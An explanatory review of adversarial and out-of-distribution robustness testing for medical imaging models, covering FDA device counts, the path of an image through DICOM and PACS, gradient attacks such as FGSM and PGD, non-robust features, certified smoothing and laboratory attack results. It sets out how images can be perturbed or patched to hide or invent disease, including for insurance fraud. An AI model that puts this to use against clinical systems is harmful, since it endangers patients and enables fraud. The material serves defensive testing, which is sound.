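# Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Robustness Testing for Medical Imaging Models

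## Imaging models, the path of an image, and the inputs that cause failure

A medical imaging model is a program that takes an image of the body, such as an X-ray, CT scan, mammogram, retinal photograph or digitised tissue slide, and returns a judgement, such as a score for a disease, an outline around a suspicious area or a place in the queue of scans waiting for a doctor. Most current models are neural networks. Instead of writing rules for them, developers adjust millions of numerical parameters until the outputs match the diagnoses attached to a large collection of images, then check the result on images they kept aside. Robustness testing deals with the images that this check leaves out. Adversarial testing covers images that someone altered to mislead the model. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing covers images unlike the ones the developers worked with, whether or not anyone intended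 the difference.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the same total and dates the newest decision to 29 June 2026. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, reported 1,016 devices for December 2024, with 76.5% in radiology. Part of the growth since then comes from older decisions that the FDA added late. IntuitionLabs counts 1,098 decisions on the current list dated before 2025.

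Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that each row in the FDA's list is an authorisation, so these figures can count a new version of an old product again. The FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, so it can miss devices whose summaries lack them. "Radiology" is the name of a review panel, and its scope differs from that of imaging: it includes software for planning radiotherapy, while ophthalmology and pathology have separate panels. A device can also be listed without anyone having measured its effect on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found a link to a registered prospective trial for 34 of the 1,357 devices examined.

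### From the scanner to the radiologist

Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain and the doctor suspects a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. The hospital has a model that looks for this on chest X-rays. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built a similar model in order to attack it. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used network already trained on everyday photographs, on public chest X-rays labelled either "pneumothorax" or "no finding". Commercial products differ in the details but process images in much the same way.

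An image's path starts at the X-ray machine, where a radiographer positions the patient, a detector turns the rays that pass through the body into a grid of numbers, and the manufacturer's software adjusts contrast and sharpness. The image can vary unintentionally at this stage if the patient slumps or cannot hold a breath, monitoring wires lie across the lung, or staff use a portable machine at the bedside because the patient is too ill to stand. Mitra and colleagues cite an analysis of FDA adverse event reports in which problems with acquiring data accounted for over 80% of the events involving machine-learning devices, though the analysis was not limited to imaging devices. Deliberate interference at this stage requires access to the machine or its attached computer. Such access is plausible, since the same paper describes a retinal camera, used with an authorised detector of diabetic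 eye disease, whose accompanying PC ran Windows 7, an operating system with known vulnerabilities.

The machine saves its image as a DICOM file. DICOM is the standard format and protocol for storing and sending medical images. Each file holds the pixels and a header containing the patient's name, the view, the machine's settings, and instructions for display. One header field records whether high pixel values mean white or black. If the field is wrong, or the receiving software ignores it, the model gets an image with black and white reversed. Someone with write access to the file could alter the pixels or just change the patient's name. The standard supports encryption and digital signatures but does not require hospitals to use them.

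From there the file goes to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores it and delivers copies to radiologists' screens and to other software. A badly written routing rule may send a side view to a model built for frontal views, and heavy compression may discard fine detail. Mitra and colleagues list the PACS server as a possible way into an authorised breast cancer detector, through a known, remotely exploitable vulnerability. If an intruder changes the stored file, both the radiologist and the model receive the altered image. If the intruder changes only the copy on its way to the model, the radiologist still sees the original and may notice that the model's output makes no sense.

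Before the model can use the image, a preprocessing script has to shrink it and rescale its grey values, often to a range from 0 to 1. A chest X-ray may measure more than 2,000 pixels a side, while a common input size for networks like ResNet-50 is 224 pixels a side. Shrinking a 2,240-pixel-wide square image to that size turns every hundred original pixels into one, and the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung can fade or vanish. A routine software update that changes the shrinking method will change every image slightly. Preprocessing also makes attacks harder, because a faint alteration to the original file has to survive the shrinking. A laboratory test that alters the image after shrinking avoids this difficulty.

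The model then reduces the pixels to a single score, such as 0.62. The manufacturer or the hospital sets an operating threshold, and the device reports a finding when the score is above it. The device might then mark the scan and move it to the top of the radiologist's list. A threshold chosen for one group of patients may work badly for another, and anyone who can edit the configuration can stop the device from reporting findings without altering any image. Finally, the radiologist reads the X-ray alongside the model's output, though some devices omit this step. Finlayson and colleagues note that in April 2018 the FDA announced the first approval of a computer vision algorithm for diagnosis without a clinician's input.

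### What the scores measure

Most of the evidence on robustness is a drop in one of three measures. An invented example has 100 patients, 10 with a pneumothorax and 90 without, and one model used at two different thresholds.

| Operating threshold | Flagged, of 10 with pneumothorax | Flagged, of 90 without | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 8/10 = 80% | 81/90 = 90% |
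| 0.3 | 9 | 18 | 9/10 = 90% | 72/90 = 80% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the device does not flag. Lowering the threshold detects one more collapsed lung but adds nine false alarms. Even at a threshold of 0.5, more than half of the 17 flags are false because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones.

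AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. The 10 patients with a pneumothorax and the 90 without form 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the patient with the pneumothorax has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUROC is 810/900 = 0.90.

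This makes AUROC convenient for comparing models, but it also means AUROC can hide a failure completely. If a new X-ray machine produces paler images and all the model's scores are halved, the order of the patients stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.90. But no score now exceeds 0.5, so a device with its threshold at 0.5 misses all ten patients. Real shifts rarely change every score by the same factor, but a test that gives only the AUROC doesn't show whether the device would still work at the threshold the hospital uses.

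A more basic problem is that the data behind these measures usually come from the same collection as the development data. Developers split the collection at random, fit the model on the larger part and test it on the rest, the held-out sample. Finlayson and colleagues used a split of 85% to 15% for their pneumothorax model, and they split by patient so that images of the same person would not land on both sides. This procedure gives a good estimate of how the model would do on more images from the same source. It gives little information about other sources, because both parts share whatever is peculiar to the collection. Suppose that many of the pneumothorax images come from patients who already have a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. A model could score very well on the held-out images by detecting the tube, because those images contain tubes too. The tube is a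 shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the development data without being a sign of the disease. An untreated patient in the emergency department has no tube, so the model could miss the pneumothorax. A larger held-out sample from the same collection would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal this problem.

### Four kinds of troublesome input

A small adversarial perturbation is a faint change, calculated rather than random, that leaves the image looking the same to a person. Someone might push our patient's score below the threshold by adding a pattern to the X-ray that changes no pixel by more than 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Finlayson and colleagues describe such inputs as occupying a comparatively small part of the space of possible images, which suggests that testers have to search for them because they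 are unlikely to find them by chance.

In a manipulated image, someone has added, removed or fabricated visible clinical content, for instance by painting healthy lung over the collapsed part. A perturbed image still shows the disease, but the model misreads it. If an image has been skilfully manipulated, the model may read it correctly and still be wrong about the patient. Making the model more resistant to small perturbations does not prevent this error, and a radiologist looking at the same file may be fooled as well.

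The third kind is an image from a shifted distribution, meaning that the data in use differ systematically from the development data. For example, a model developed on X-rays of patients standing in front of a fixed machine might now receive bedside X-rays from an intensive care unit, each of which is ordinary in that setting.

An edge case is a rare clinical situation that ordinary test sets seldom or never contain, such as a patient whose heart lies on the right side of the chest.

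The categories overlap. For example, in the mid-20th century some surgeons treated tuberculosis by packing plastic balls into the chest to keep the diseased lung collapsed, and a few patients still had them in old age. On an X-ray, the balls appear as a cluster of dark circles where lung ought to be. This image is an edge case because almost nobody has such an implant, and it is OOD because the development data very probably contained nothing like it. The model might mistake the circles for air or not react to them at all. No attack is involved, since the file is authentic and every system on its path worked as designed, so a security specialist who examined those systems would find nothing to report.

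Other combinations are possible. The bedside X-rays are OOD for the model but aren't edge cases, because the intensive care unit produces them every day. A rare disease with a handful of examples in the development data is an edge case but arguably not OOD. An attacker could also perturb an image that was already unfamiliar to the model. The labels are therefore best treated as separate judgments about whether someone intended the change, whether the image still matches the patient, how unfamiliar it is to the model, and how rare the situation is. A test that settles one of these can leave the others unresolved.

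### Who might alter an image

A test that uses inputs deliberately made to cause failure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The cases of three people illustrate how threat models differ.

An outsider might break into a hospital network to extort money or cause harm, for example. In the threat model used by Mitra and colleagues, such an attacker compromises another connected device and uses it to feed false data to the model, so securing the AI device alone is not enough. They examined 15 authorised devices from several specialties and judged 11 susceptible by matching known attacks on similar models with known vulnerabilities in connected equipment. The figure therefore reflects opportunities for attack, not successful break-ins.

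An insider, such as a PACS administrator or an engineer at the manufacturer, does not need to break in. The administrator can use a legitimate account to replace a stored image, perhaps to hide a missed diagnosis. The engineer may also have the model's parameters.

The last person is a clinician or claimant who routinely submits images and alters them beforehand. Finlayson and colleagues gave this case the most attention because it requires no access to the model or the computers that run it. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before paying, which would give a dishonest provider a reason to alter borderline images so that they pass. They argued that an insurer could detect an X-ray substituted from another patient by comparing it with earlier images, since medical images are often as individual as fingerprints, whereas a perturbation leaves the patient's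 identity intact. Expert reviewers would also struggle to expose the fraud where specialists already disagree about the diagnosis. The argument about incentives is plausible, but it relies on a forecast of how insurers would behave and doesn't show that anyone has committed this fraud.

These people differ in what they know about the model as well as in what they can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change to the image will move the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without the parameters and has to rely on the model's outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that an image that fools the substitute also fools the target. Finlayson and colleagues thought medicine was unusually exposed to attacks using substitute models because so many published systems start from the same few pretrained networks.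 The engineer could mount a white-box attack, while the outsider and the claimant would normally be limited to black-box attacks. Researchers often test white-box attacks anyway, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less.

No single kind of study covers all these inputs and people. Theory can explain why tiny perturbations work, at least for models simple enough to analyse. Laboratory attacks show what someone with a stated level of access could do to a particular model, but not whether anyone would. Researchers measure the effect of accidental change by adding noise and blur under controlled conditions, or by using images from other hospitals, where many things differ at once. Collections of rare cases expose failures hidden by average results, and tests of OOD detectors show how often software can catch an unfamiliar image before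 anyone relies on the result. Experiments with radiologists show whether the last person on the path notices a manipulated image, and penetration tests show whether an intruder could reach the images. Records from devices in use are the most direct evidence of actual harm, but they contain only the failures that somebody recognised and reported.

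## Theory: why a tiny change to an image can reverse a diagnosis

An attack on an imaging model is a search for the worst permitted change to an image. Suppose the attacker has a chest X-ray x with the correct label y, "pneumothorax", and wants the model to miss it. The model's parameters, written θ, stay as they are. The attacker needs a measure of how wrong the model is, and developers already have one because they use it in training. The loss L(θ, x, y) is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The attacker adds a change δ, one small number for each pixel, and tries to make the loss as large as possible within the perturbation budget ε:

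maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) places this formula inside a second problem for the developer, which is to choose θ so that the worst loss, averaged over all images, is as small as possible. Solving the inner problem is attacking the model, and solving the outer one is adversarial training. If the worst loss really is small for an image, no permitted change can fool the model on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. The guarantee does not cover other changes, such as those introduced by an unfamiliar scanner, and a limit on each pixel is only a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person".

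Attackers use approximate methods because nobody can check every δ. Even if each pixel of a 224 × 224 image could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2 to the power of 50,176 combinations.

### One step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the simplest approximation available, a straight line. Let gᵢ be the gradient at pixel i, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a small enough change,

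L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel has its own term in this sum, so the attacker can deal with the pixels one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to brighten the pixel by the full ε, and where it is negative, to darken it by the full ε:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ)

The loss then rises by about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). This is the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because training software already computes gradients, and one extra pass gives the gradient for every pixel. The attacker must also keep the image valid by clipping any pixel value outside the range from black to white, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

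A straight-line approximation is exact for a linear model, so the gradient-sign attack finds the most damaging change of a given size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. One gradient-sign step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. That is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them. The same researchers also showed an adversarial example for a deep network that classified photographs, using ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

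A deep network's loss is curved, so the gradient at the original image becomes a worse guide as the image moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. If α is the step size and xᵗ the image after t steps, the next image is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ) )

where gᵗ is the gradient at xᵗ and Π is the projection. The projection replaces an image that has strayed outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. With a limit per pixel this is only clipping. Take a pixel that starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.005. Four steps upwards bring it to 0.520. A fifth would bring it to 0.525, so the projection puts it back to 0.520. If the gradient at that pixel later changes sign, the pixel is free to come down again, and a single-step attack has no way to make that correction.

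PGD can still get stuck on a low peak of the loss, so testers restart it from random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for individual images of digits and small everyday objects. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much higher ones, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. A failed PGD attack is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a model is robust.

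### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Adding random noise of size ε to images and counting a model's errors takes little compute and needs no gradients, but a toy model shows what this test would miss. Suppose the model multiplies each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Let ε be 0.02, the limit Finlayson and colleagues set when they ran 20 steps of PGD against clinical classifiers.

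An attacker who chooses the sign of every change to suit the sign of its weight moves the score by

50,176 × 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 1.0

Now toss a coin for each pixel to decide whether it goes up or down by 0.02. Most of the contributions cancel. The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the effect, is

√50,176 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 224 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.0045

Both images differ from the original by exactly 0.02 at every pixel, yet the attack moves the score 224 times as far.

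Suppose the score is the log-odds of disease, which is the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A patient with a probability of 0.62 then has a score of about 0.49. The attack lowers the score to −0.51, a probability of 0.37, so a device with a threshold of 0.5 reports nothing. Typical random noise leaves the probability between 0.619 and 0.621. Noise would have to change every pixel by about 4.5 to typically have as large an effect as the attack, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

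The factor of 224 is the square root of the number of pixels. It is the largest factor possible for a linear model of this size, and it applies when all weights are equally large. If only a tenth of the pixels had any weight, the factor would be about 71. Either way, a tester could draw random noise for years without finding the damaging pattern, so a noise test cannot replace an attack test.

Training on noise is also a poor defence. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, an unprotected network misclassified 89.4% of gradient-sign images. A network trained on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2%, whereas one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. Noise tests are still useful for measuring how well models handle accidental image damage, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses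 them this way on medical images.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the same arithmetic explained the weakness of deep networks. Designers build these networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such parts are easier to train, and an image has so many pixels that tiny aligned changes add up. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this linear explanation as the generally accepted one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against it, based on an exact count of the places where a network's response bends along a line leading away from an image. The linear explanation predicts that the original image and its gradient-sign version lie on the same straight stretch. They did not, and the response bent more often in the attack direction than in random directions. The arithmetic still proves that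 linear models are vulnerable. For deep networks, it explains why the gradient is so useful to an attacker, but not what the damaging patterns are.

### Signals that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the patterns are real information about the label. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, and writes the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so that the sign of f(x) tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker adds a change δ to each image, within the budget, to make y · f(x + δ) as small as possible. A useful feature that is not robust predicts the label on unaltered images but fails this second test. Training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label,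 so the model will learn such features whether or not people can see them.

A hypothetical medical example is a slight change in the grain of the lung on X-rays with a pneumothorax, too faint for a radiologist to notice. The change might come from the disease itself or from the portable machine that staff use for the sickest patients, in which case it is also a shortcut. The definition does not distinguish between the two.

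To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of deliberately mislabelled images. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and picked a new category for each at random. They then perturbed each photograph slightly until an existing model assigned it to the new category, and labelled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. The perturbations therefore contained information about the real categories and were not just quirks of the first model.

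A perturbation towards "cat" might add a trace of visible cat, which the new model could learn from. In a second version of the experiment, which makes this explanation less likely, Ilyas and colleagues assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, became cats. A model relying on visible features would then have given wrong answers on the ordinary test, but the new model still got 43.7% right.

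The theory also explains why black-box attacks that use a substitute model work, since two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images and found that the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original model's adversarial examples.

### The April 2026 study of biomedical images

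Photographs of cats and dogs need not be a guide to tissue slides. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small, standardised medical images. They reduced every image to 32 × 32 pixels and used the same network design throughout, without pretraining, so that no features could come in from other data. For each dataset they compared three kinds of model:

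- a standard model, trained on the original images;
- a "non-robust-only" model, trained on perturbed images with randomly chosen new labels, as in the experiment with cats and dogs;
- an adversarially trained model, which had to classify correctly and also keep its output stable when 10 steps of PGD altered the image.

The budget was ε = 4/255, or about 0.016, for the perturbed training images, the adversarial training and the final attack. They tuned each model's training settings separately on validation images, so a badly tuned model is less likely to explain the results. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so that a common diagnosis could not dominate the score.

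The non-robust-only models did far better than guessing on all five datasets. Their accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue slides), where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing would give 50%. The PneumoniaMNIST result is only about two points below the adversarially trained model's, which suggests that patterns invisible to a radiologist carry nearly enough information to do this task at this resolution. However, some visible information may have leaked into the perturbed images, and the study did not report the fixed-rule version that Ilyas and colleagues used to control for that.

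The standard models had the best accuracy on clean images, 88.55% on PathMNIST and 82.90% on OctMNIST (retinal scans). Adversarial training reduced these to 76.08% and 72.60%. Over the five datasets the loss was between 2 and 12 percentage points. Mouton and colleagues then attacked the models with AutoAttack, a set of several strong attacks that runs without hand-tuning. The standard models scored 0% on every dataset, apart from a single breast image that one of them still classified correctly. The adversarially trained models held up much better:

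| Dataset | Images | Adversarially trained model, clean | Same model, AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slices | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST | Ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Mouton and colleagues also tested the models on copies of the images degraded with blur, noise, altered contrast and heavy compression. The adversarially trained models did better than the standard ones on all five datasets except PneumoniaMNIST. On OctMNIST, the standard model fell to 27.72% and the adversarially trained one to 60.90%, and on PathMNIST they fell to 24.89% and 45.78%. None of the models had trained on such images, and Mouton and colleagues concede that doing so might narrow the gap. They also point out that testing on artificially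 degraded images cannot replace testing on images from other hospitals.

The small 32 × 32 images have 1,024 pixels each, and a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many. In the linear picture, more pixels give an attacker more tiny changes to add up, so a full-size model trained in the same way may not keep 57 to 74% of its answers under the same ε. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends at higher resolution but did not test this.

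### The price of robustness

These results quantify a trade-off that Finlayson and colleagues had raised as an ethical problem, namely how much diagnostic accuracy it is right to give up for every patient to protect against an attack that may never come. On OctMNIST, the adversarially trained model loses 10.3 points on clean images and gains 59 on attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, it makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 15% of the images are attacked, which no hospital expects. On degraded images the gain is 33 points, so the break-even share is about 24%, which is conceivable for a clinic with poor equipment. An average is the wrong measure if a single altered scan could do great harm or support a large fraud, and then the case for adversarial training depends on how bad the rare attack would be. Mouton and colleagues say the choice depends on the deployment setting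 and suggest finding out which trade-off clinicians prefer.

Whether adversarial training must reduce clean accuracy depends partly on why models are vulnerable. If a model gets part of its accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse, training it to ignore them must make it less accurate on clean images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) also observes that adversarial training usually reduces clean performance. But Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust model, while ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training even lowered the clean error slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Network size also matters, since Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably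 more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images. Mouton and colleagues kept the network design fixed, so the drop of 2 to 12 points they measured may overstate what a larger network would lose.

Researchers have proposed competing explanations for the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute it to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by letting them overlap. The overlap does little harm when only a few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their small spillovers onto one target feature add up, as the pixels did in the toy model. In small networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, more overlap generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. That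 would also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy, because a network with less overlap has room for fewer features.

The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not change the overlap in a real image classifier, so they could only show indirect signs that more robust versions had less of it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and presents this explanation as a complement to others. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects superposition with non-robust features, since the features that a network drops during adversarial training are those that interfere most with others.

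*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that all adversarial examples exploit real features. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and checked whether the altered photographs also affected four others that differed only in their random starting point. When only very small changes were allowed, many that fooled the first network hardly affected the other four, so they exploited weaknesses specific to that network. When larger changes were allowed, most carried over, as the theory of Ilyas and colleagues predicts. The network-specific changes were also easy to undo. When the researchers took examples chosen for not carrying over and applied the small rotations, crops and colour shifts used in training, the attacked network returned to the original label about 86% of the time.

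If this holds for medical images, an outsider working with a substitute model would have to rely mainly on shared features, while an engineer with access to the parameters could also use the blind spots. A developer might be able to remove blind spots without losing diagnostic information. Removing non-robust features is riskier. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are small patterns closely tied to visible, meaningful ones, and in a scan such a small pattern could be a genuine sign of disease.

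### Certified robustness

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack may succeed where PGD failed. A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size alters the model's answer for a particular image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtained such proofs for large networks with a system that adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of the image, runs the model on them and returns the most common answer. The noise at each pixel follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.

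Let pA be the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The vote cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The total change here is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

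The proof is easiest to follow with two possible answers, A and B. Altering the image by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ, so some copies that used to get A may now get B. Cohen and colleagues worked out which model, among all those that give A with probability pA before the shift, would give A least often after it. That model is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even this model still gives A more than half the time if the shift is shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). Every other model in the group gives A at least as often, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

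For σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two positions are +2.33 and −2.33, and

R = 0.125 × 4.65 ≈ 0.58

An attacker could reach the certified radius of 0.58 by changing one pixel by 0.58, or by changing all 50,176 pixels by 0.58 / 224 ≈ 0.0026 each, which is less than one grey level in an 8-bit image. The attack in the toy model changed every pixel by 0.02, for a total change of 0.02 × 224 = 4.48, nearly eight times the certified radius. The certificate therefore does not rule out such an attack, although the attack might still fail against the vote.

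Certifying a radius of 4.48 would take far more noise. The system has to estimate pA by sampling, and Cohen and colleagues calculated that certifying a radius of four times σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies, even if the model classifies them all the same way. With that many copies, σ would have to be about 1.1, which is more than the full range from black to white. Larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, because the eye or a network can average over neighbouring pixels, but it may not take much noise to hide a faint lung edge.

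Smoothing does not make random noise a valid test of adversarial robustness. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical total size of 0.25 × 224 = 56, almost a hundred times the radius it certifies. The guarantee also applies only to the vote over noisy copies of the image, so the original model may still be easy to attack. The certificate does not show that the vote's diagnosis is correct.

In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, the vote with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly. For 49% of images, the answer was both correct and certified to a radius of at least 0.5. Each certificate took 110 seconds. Without a certificate, an answer took 0.15 seconds and 100 noisy copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could try to force more abstentions. With σ = 1.00, ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and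 only 12% of images had a correct answer certified to a radius of 3.0. Smoothing therefore also involves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which is inherent to smoothed models according to several analyses cited in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

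## Laboratory attacks on imaging models

Later studies still cite the experiments Finlayson and colleagues ran in 2018. Besides the pneumothorax model, they trained one model to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and another to find melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin. All three were ResNet-50 networks. The researchers attacked each model with PGD at ε = 0.02, about five grey levels in an 8-bit image, first using the model's own parameters and then by transfer. For the transfer attacks, they trained a second network of the same design, calculated the perturbations on it, and gave the altered images to the original model.

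Finlayson and colleagues also tried adversarial patches, which can change one area of an image by any amount but leave the rest alone. They optimised each patch over the whole training set, with random positions and rotations, so that it would work on any image. The table gives the accuracy of the three models.

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
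| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

The models' average confidence on the white-box PGD images was 100.0%, compared with 90 to 96% on unaltered images, so a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would not have caught these errors. In the transfer attacks, the substitute model had the same design as the target, so an attacker who has to guess the design might do worse.

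Finlayson and colleagues used natural patches as controls because an adversarial patch might fool a model simply by hiding part of the lung or by containing tissue typical of the other diagnosis. They made the control patches from the image that the model assigned most confidently to the wrong class, and pasted them in at the same scale. Accuracy fell much less than with the adversarial patches, so neither hiding the anatomy nor adding tissue typical of the other diagnosis can explain a fall to zero. But the control patches still reduced the AUROC to 0.539 for the X-rays and 0.482 for the skin images, which is close to chance. X-ray accuracy probably stayed high, at 92.1%, only because most of the test patients had no pneumothorax.

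An adversarial patch does not depend on the image it is added to, so someone could attach it to a camera lens before the picture is taken. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture. The fingerprint could reveal a perturbation added later, but it would not reveal a patch on the lens, because the original image would already contain it.

### Running an attack test

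To test how well the pneumothorax device from the earlier example withstands attack, a tester first has to decide who the attacker is and what that person can change. A white-box attack is appropriate if the attacker is an engineer who has the model's parameters. For a claimant who submits files, the tester needs a transferred attack that changes the original file before the device shrinks it. The budget, ε, should also depend on the attacker. It makes sense to test several values, including one so large that every model ought to fail, because if the model doesn't fail there, the attack is usually broken.

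Accuracy alone can understate the effect of an attack. At a threshold of 0.5, the example device flagged 8 of 10 patients with a pneumothorax and correctly passed 81 of 90 without, for an accuracy of 89%. If an attacker hides every pneumothorax, accuracy falls only to 81%, but sensitivity falls from 80% to zero. The tester should therefore attack in both directions, hiding disease in one run and inventing it in another, and report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use.

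A weak attack can make a model look safe. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, attacked networks of several sizes with the single-step gradient-sign method and PGD. On retinal scans, a ResNet-50 kept 68.65% of its answers under the single-step attack and 36.13% under PGD with the same perturbation budget. Testing with only the single-step attack would therefore have given a robustness figure nearly twice as high as PGD did. Even the PGD figure is only an upper limit, since another attack might do better.

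More steps do not help if the gradient is zero. In the toy model from the discussion of random noise, a patient had a score of 0.49 and an attack could lower it by 1.0. Multiplying the model's output by 100 changes no diagnosis, because every patient stays on the same side of the threshold. But the patient's score is now 49, and the corresponding probability is so close to 1 that a computer working at ordinary precision stores it as exactly 1. The loss and its gradient at every pixel are then zero. PGD multiplies its step by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the image doesn't change and the test records a failed attack. Yet the old perturbation lowers the new model's score by 100, to −51, and the device misses the pneumothorax just as before.

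Researchers call this a hidden or obfuscated gradient. It can also arise by accident, for instance when preprocessing rounds grey values to a few levels. A small change to a pixel then usually has no effect. Finlayson and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis in which researchers quickly broke a series of promising defences that depended on hidden gradients.

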